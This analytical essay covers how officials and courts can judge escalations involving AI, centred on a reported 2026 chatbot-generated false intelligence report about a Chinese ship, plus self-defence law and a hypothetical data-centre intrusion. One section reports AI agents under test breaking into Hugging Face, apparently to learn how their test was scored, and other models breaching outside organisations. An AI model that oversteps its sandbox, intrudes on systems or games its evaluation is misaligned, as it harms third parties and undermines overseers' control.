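Attacks that governments considered and rejected may provide better evidence, as they did for nuclear programmes, but any discussion of attacking DeepSeek, Anthropic or OpenAI would still be secret.

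## Judging an AI-enabled escalation

Officials who must judge an escalation while it is under way do not have the private records that historians eventually get, and a court may have to rule while one side's files are still closed. Both can avoid many errors by separating five questions:

1. What happened?
2. Did anyone order it?
3. What did AI contribute that people would not have done anyway?
4. What did each side believe about its options and its strength?
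5. Was the response justified?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a leader can deliberately order an attack because of a false report, and a leader who sincerely sees no alternative to force can still break the law by using it.

### What happened: the report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported a near miss between American forces and a Chinese ship. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran, and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Some later accounts misdate the incident. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, summarising an article in The National Interest, dates it to 26 September, eight days after CNN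 published its story.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarizes CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report. American forces prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found the error and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

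CNN's story rests on four anonymous sources. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, all four said the military had moved towards an interception, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board. Dozens of articles that retell CNN's story add no independent evidence. A Pentagon official quoted in Infobae's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026) promised rigorous verification of intelligence but would not discuss specific reports or alleged plans, which neither confirms nor denies the story.

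Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate. But their letter cited public reporting, and IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released did not independently establish the failures. The Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* used the story to argue for cooperation on AI safety. The analysts had no evidence beyond CNN's, and their comments are not an official Chinese position.

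A false AI-assisted report plausibly led to real military preparations. Several people with knowledge of the case seem to have said so, but no government has confirmed it. The most quoted claim, that the report "almost started a war", is much weaker because it is one source's opinion about what China would have done after a boarding that never took place. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* also notes that there is too little public evidence to know whether a clash would have followed.

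### Whether anyone ordered it

In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) distinguish two ways AI could affect a decision to go to war. In automated self-defence, a machine's own action starts the fighting, for example when it responds to a cyberattack. In decision support, a machine supplies predictions or recommendations and people decide. The ship case belongs to decision support, because the chatbot supplied a false finding to people who then prepared a deliberate operation and gave the orders.

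The AI intrusions of 2026 are harder to classify because no person seems to have chosen the targets. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the software platform Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Later that month, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Australia blamed an American company's system for an intrusion into a government health portal, but there is no public evidence that anyone ordered that intrusion either.

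The companies did not always know what their own systems had done. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI took another four days to find that its agents were probably responsible. The earliest of Anthropic's breaches dated back to April. If a foreign government had asked Washington about one of these intrusions on the day it happened, American officials could have honestly denied knowing about it and still been wrong about who was responsible.

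American and Chinese specialists have proposed a hotline that would help in such cases. According to BOL News, a government could also use it to say that an act was still under investigation, so officials could respond quickly without claiming knowledge they don't have.

Saying that nobody ordered an escalation can obscure an earlier decision to allow it. A government makes such a decision when it lets a defensive system respond automatically to suspicious activity, even though no official chooses the moment of the response. Specialists cited by BOL News worry that another country could mistake such a response for a deliberate attack and retaliate before anyone has worked out what happened.

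International law treats an army's unordered acts differently from a company's. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state answers for its armed forces even when they exceed their orders. The same rule would presumably cover an AI agent that those forces operate. A private company's act counts as the state's only in limited circumstances, mainly if the state directed or controlled the act or later adopted it as its own.

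The Australian intrusion therefore would not by itself make the United States responsible for an attack on Australia. But the International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Once a government learns of a continuing intrusion from its territory, it can no longer claim that it did not know, so the victim has a legal as well as a practical reason to notify that government promptly.

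### What AI contributed

People also misidentify ships and aircraft without using a chatbot. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship, which waited at sea for weeks before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none of the chemicals. In December 2024 the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet after mistaking it for a Houthi anti-ship missile. A Navy investigation found that a series of problems led to the mistake, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

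To determine what AI added to the 2026 case, an investigator has to ask what the analyst would have done without it. The analyst might have made the same mistake, asked a specialist, or reached no conclusion. The investigator could give the original manifest and intercepts to twenty analysts who have no chatbot and do not know the outcome. If none of them identified nuclear components, but the chatbot did so in most of a hundred repeated runs, AI probably caused the error. If eight of the analysts made the same identification, the intelligence itself was misleading.

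AI also seems to have made the false finding look more reliable. Officers are used to trusting reports in the standard format, so the formatting may have hidden how little anyone had checked the finding. Erskine and Miller discuss the related problem of automation bias, the tendency to trust and follow computer output. They add that a language model generates text based on probability rather than truth, so users who think of it as a careful colleague will be unprepared for its failures.

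The analyst could have caught the error by checking the finding before circulating it, and commanders could have caught it by asking for the finding's basis before aircraft took off. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led early Pentagon work on AI, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also described targeting as a career field that had withered over two decades. If too few trained people are left to check reports, removing the chatbot would eliminate one source of errors but would not restore the checks.

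The number of reports matters as well as their accuracy. Suppose analysts write 1,000 reports a year without AI, and two of them raise false alarms. With AI, the error rate falls by half, to one in 1,000, but analysts write ten times as many reports, so they raise ten false alarms a year. A military could truthfully claim that AI had made its reports more accurate while its commanders faced more crises based on false ones. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and that there were no joint standards for catching AI mistakes in targeting, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Without a count of both accurate and false reports, nobody can say whether the problem is growing.

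### What each side believed

The ship story contains almost no evidence that American commanders feared China's rise or felt confident of defeating it. They seem to have believed that they could reach a dangerous cargo but might soon lose the chance. That deadline had nothing to do with a shift in power between the two countries. It is also unknown whether Beijing knew of the planned boarding.

If the boarding had gone ahead, Chinese leaders would have had to guess why. They might have suspected an attempt to humiliate China or the start of a blockade, but probably not a chatbot's error. An American explanation that the ship was carrying nuclear components would have sounded like a pretext to anyone who knew the real cargo. Each government could then have acted on a sincere but mistaken belief about the other.

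Tests such as timing, private statements and responses to offers can distinguish fear from confidence only after an investigator has established that a person made the decision. They don't apply to an AI agent that strays outside its test environment, because the agent has no view on its country's future. Analysts should also not use a language model to stand in for the rival's leaders, since simulations have shown that a model's choices depend heavily on how its task is worded.

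### When force is lawful

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately, and its response must be necessary and proportionate.

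Many hostile acts fall short of an armed attack. In Nicaragua's case against the United States in 1986, the International Court of Justice limited the term "armed attack" to the gravest uses of force. Copying a model's files would not qualify, whereas a cyberattack that caused many deaths probably would. Lawyers disagree about operations that do great economic damage without physical destruction, as sabotaging a training run might.

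A state that claims self-defence has to prove the facts behind its claim. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the United States argued that it had attacked Iranian oil platforms in response to a mine that damaged an American frigate. The International Court of Justice called the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the American claim of self-defence. A government that traced a cyberattack to a rival's servers, but not to the rival's officials, might fail in the same way.

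The hardest question is whether a state may strike before an attack occurs. Lawyers who consider such a strike lawful usually begin with the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces destroyed it in 1837. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Others argue that the UN Charter replaced this older right and that a state must now wait for an attack to begin.

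Webster's standard concerns how soon the attack will come, whereas a test proposed by Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of military law, concerns how soon defence will become impossible. Under this "last window of opportunity" test, a state may act when an enemy has committed itself to an armed attack and the state would lose its chance to defend itself effectively if it waited any longer. Most of the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, accepted a version of this test.

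Suppose a rival has decided to bomb a country next month, after disabling its air defences with a cyberweapon already hidden in the country's networks. Tonight is the country's only chance to destroy the weapon's control centre. On a strict reading of Webster's words, it must wait, because there is still time for deliberation. The window test would let it act tonight. Its claim of foreclosed options would then be a legal one, and it would have to show that its other means of defence are about to disappear.

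Critics object that the test would justify preventive war. A declining state can nearly always say that its chances are getting worse, as German leaders did in 1914 and Japanese leaders did in 1941. Israel made a similar argument after it bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, saying that an attack after the reactor began operating would have spread radioactive fallout. The Security Council unanimously condemned the bombing. A government frightened by a rival's AI programme could likewise argue that the last month before a new system was finished was its last chance to attack.

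Defenders reply that, besides a closing window, the enemy must have committed itself to an attack and the state must have no adequate alternative to force. Having the means to attack does not prove that commitment. Russia's railways and army reforms did not show that it had decided to invade Germany, and completing a powerful AI system would not show that its owner had decided to use it against anyone. The claim also fails if the state can protect itself by repairing a flaw or disconnecting a network.

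The reply is correct about what the test requires, but the frightened government usually decides for itself whether its enemy is committed. It may rely on secret intelligence, and a false report can look as convincing as a true one. The Security Council normally hears the case only after the strike, and a permanent member can veto any resolution against itself. The commitment requirement can therefore forbid most preventive attacks without stopping many of them, unless someone outside the frightened government examines the evidence.

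The planned boarding of the Chinese ship raises a different legal issue, because nobody has claimed that China was about to attack. A state at war may stop and search neutral merchant ships outside neutral waters if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that they are carrying military goods to its enemy. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN did not report where the ship was bound. Without that information, the public cannot tell whether this rule would have applied. If it had, a court would have had to decide whether an unchecked report gave commanders reasonable grounds.

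### A hypothetical intrusion after an AI announcement

In this hypothetical case, Country A announces an AI system that can find flaws in almost any computer network. Six days later, its engineers discover that someone has entered one of its data centres, copied files and ruined a training run, though nobody has been hurt. They trace the intrusion to servers used by a company in Country B, A's main rival.

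The timing proves little, even though it looks suspicious. Suppose agents acting without orders break into each of A's twenty large data centres about once every two months. In any six-day period, the chance of an intrusion at a particular centre is about 10%, but the chance of an intrusion at one or more of the twenty is about 86%. A's engineers may also have searched harder after the announcement and found an intrusion that began before it.

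B's leaders may have ordered the sabotage out of fear that the new system would leave them defenceless. A should look for signs that the order followed the announcement, that the damage was limited to the feared system, and that B had previously asked for limits on it. If fear was the motive, an assurance is the best response. A could offer not to use the system against B's nuclear command network and to let B check some of the safeguards, on condition that B stops the sabotage. A threat alone would strengthen B's belief that A meant to harm it.

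B could not use the last-window test to justify a forcible attack on the data centre, because A had announced a capability but had not committed to an armed attack.

If B acted out of confidence, it thought it could enter A's networks at little risk and that A would not dare respond. Evidence for this would include plans that predate the announcement, simultaneous intrusions into A's power and military networks, or a demand soon afterward. In this case a threat is the best response, provided it specifies which acts will bring which penalty. A should also show that it has closed the route the intruder used, and promise not to impose the penalty if B stops. An unconditional assurance might persuade B that it could safely do more.

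If nobody ordered the intrusion, the same agent may have entered unrelated systems, including some in B. The company's records might show that the agent's assigned task had nothing to do with A. B's officials would probably seem surprised and help stop the intrusion. If the evidence points this way, A's best response is a direct inquiry, in which it could ask B to preserve the company's records, shut down the agent and report back by a fixed time.

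To test a denial, A should withhold some details, such as the exact times of entry, and check whether the records B provides match them. Al Bayan reports a proposal that the United States and China agree in advance on what "loss of control" means and which incidents require immediate notification. Under rules like these, A could infer something from B's failure to report an incident.

A will usually have to respond before it knows which reading is right. The table gives invented scores for the harm each response might lead to, where 10 is worst.

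| A's first response | If B acted out of fear | If B acted out of confidence | If nobody ordered it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Threat | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Assurance | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Direct inquiry | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose A considers it equally likely that B acted out of fear and that B did not order the act. A threat then does less expected harm than an inquiry only if A is more than about 69% sure that B acted out of confidence. If an inquiry would give a confident B time to attack again, raising the inquiry's harm score in that case from 4 to 7, the threshold falls to about 47%. Asking first is therefore a good default when A can wait. A can make waiting safer by isolating the damaged systems and checking its other data centres.

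Under the law described above, A would have little basis for an armed response. The intrusion killed nobody and may not have been an armed attack, and the company's servers are not proof that B's government was involved. If A could prove the government's involvement, it could take countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would normally break its obligations to B. It could use them only to make B stop and repair the damage.

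### Hindsight and motive

People who know how an event ended tend to think it was always likely to end that way. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers he told of a particular outcome judged it more likely than readers he told of none, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. A fair review of the ship case would give the file to officers who did not know the report was false and ask them what they would have done.

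If the ship had really been carrying nuclear components, many people would have praised the analyst for finding them, even though the analyst had relied on an unchecked answer from a chatbot. Similarly, calling off the operation in time does not show that the military's safeguards were good, because officials may have looked at the report again by chance.

Outcomes are an even worse guide to motive. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook it for a fighter. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported it was descending. Many Iranians concluded that the United States had shot down the airliner on purpose. Some historians think this belief helped persuade Iran's leaders to accept a ceasefire with Iraq later that month, because they feared the Americans would now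 do anything to defeat them.

Country A could misread a success in the same way. If A threatens B and the intrusions stop, A's leaders may conclude that B was testing them and backed down. But the intrusions would also have stopped if a frightened B had already gained the delay it wanted, or if the company had found its agent and switched it off.
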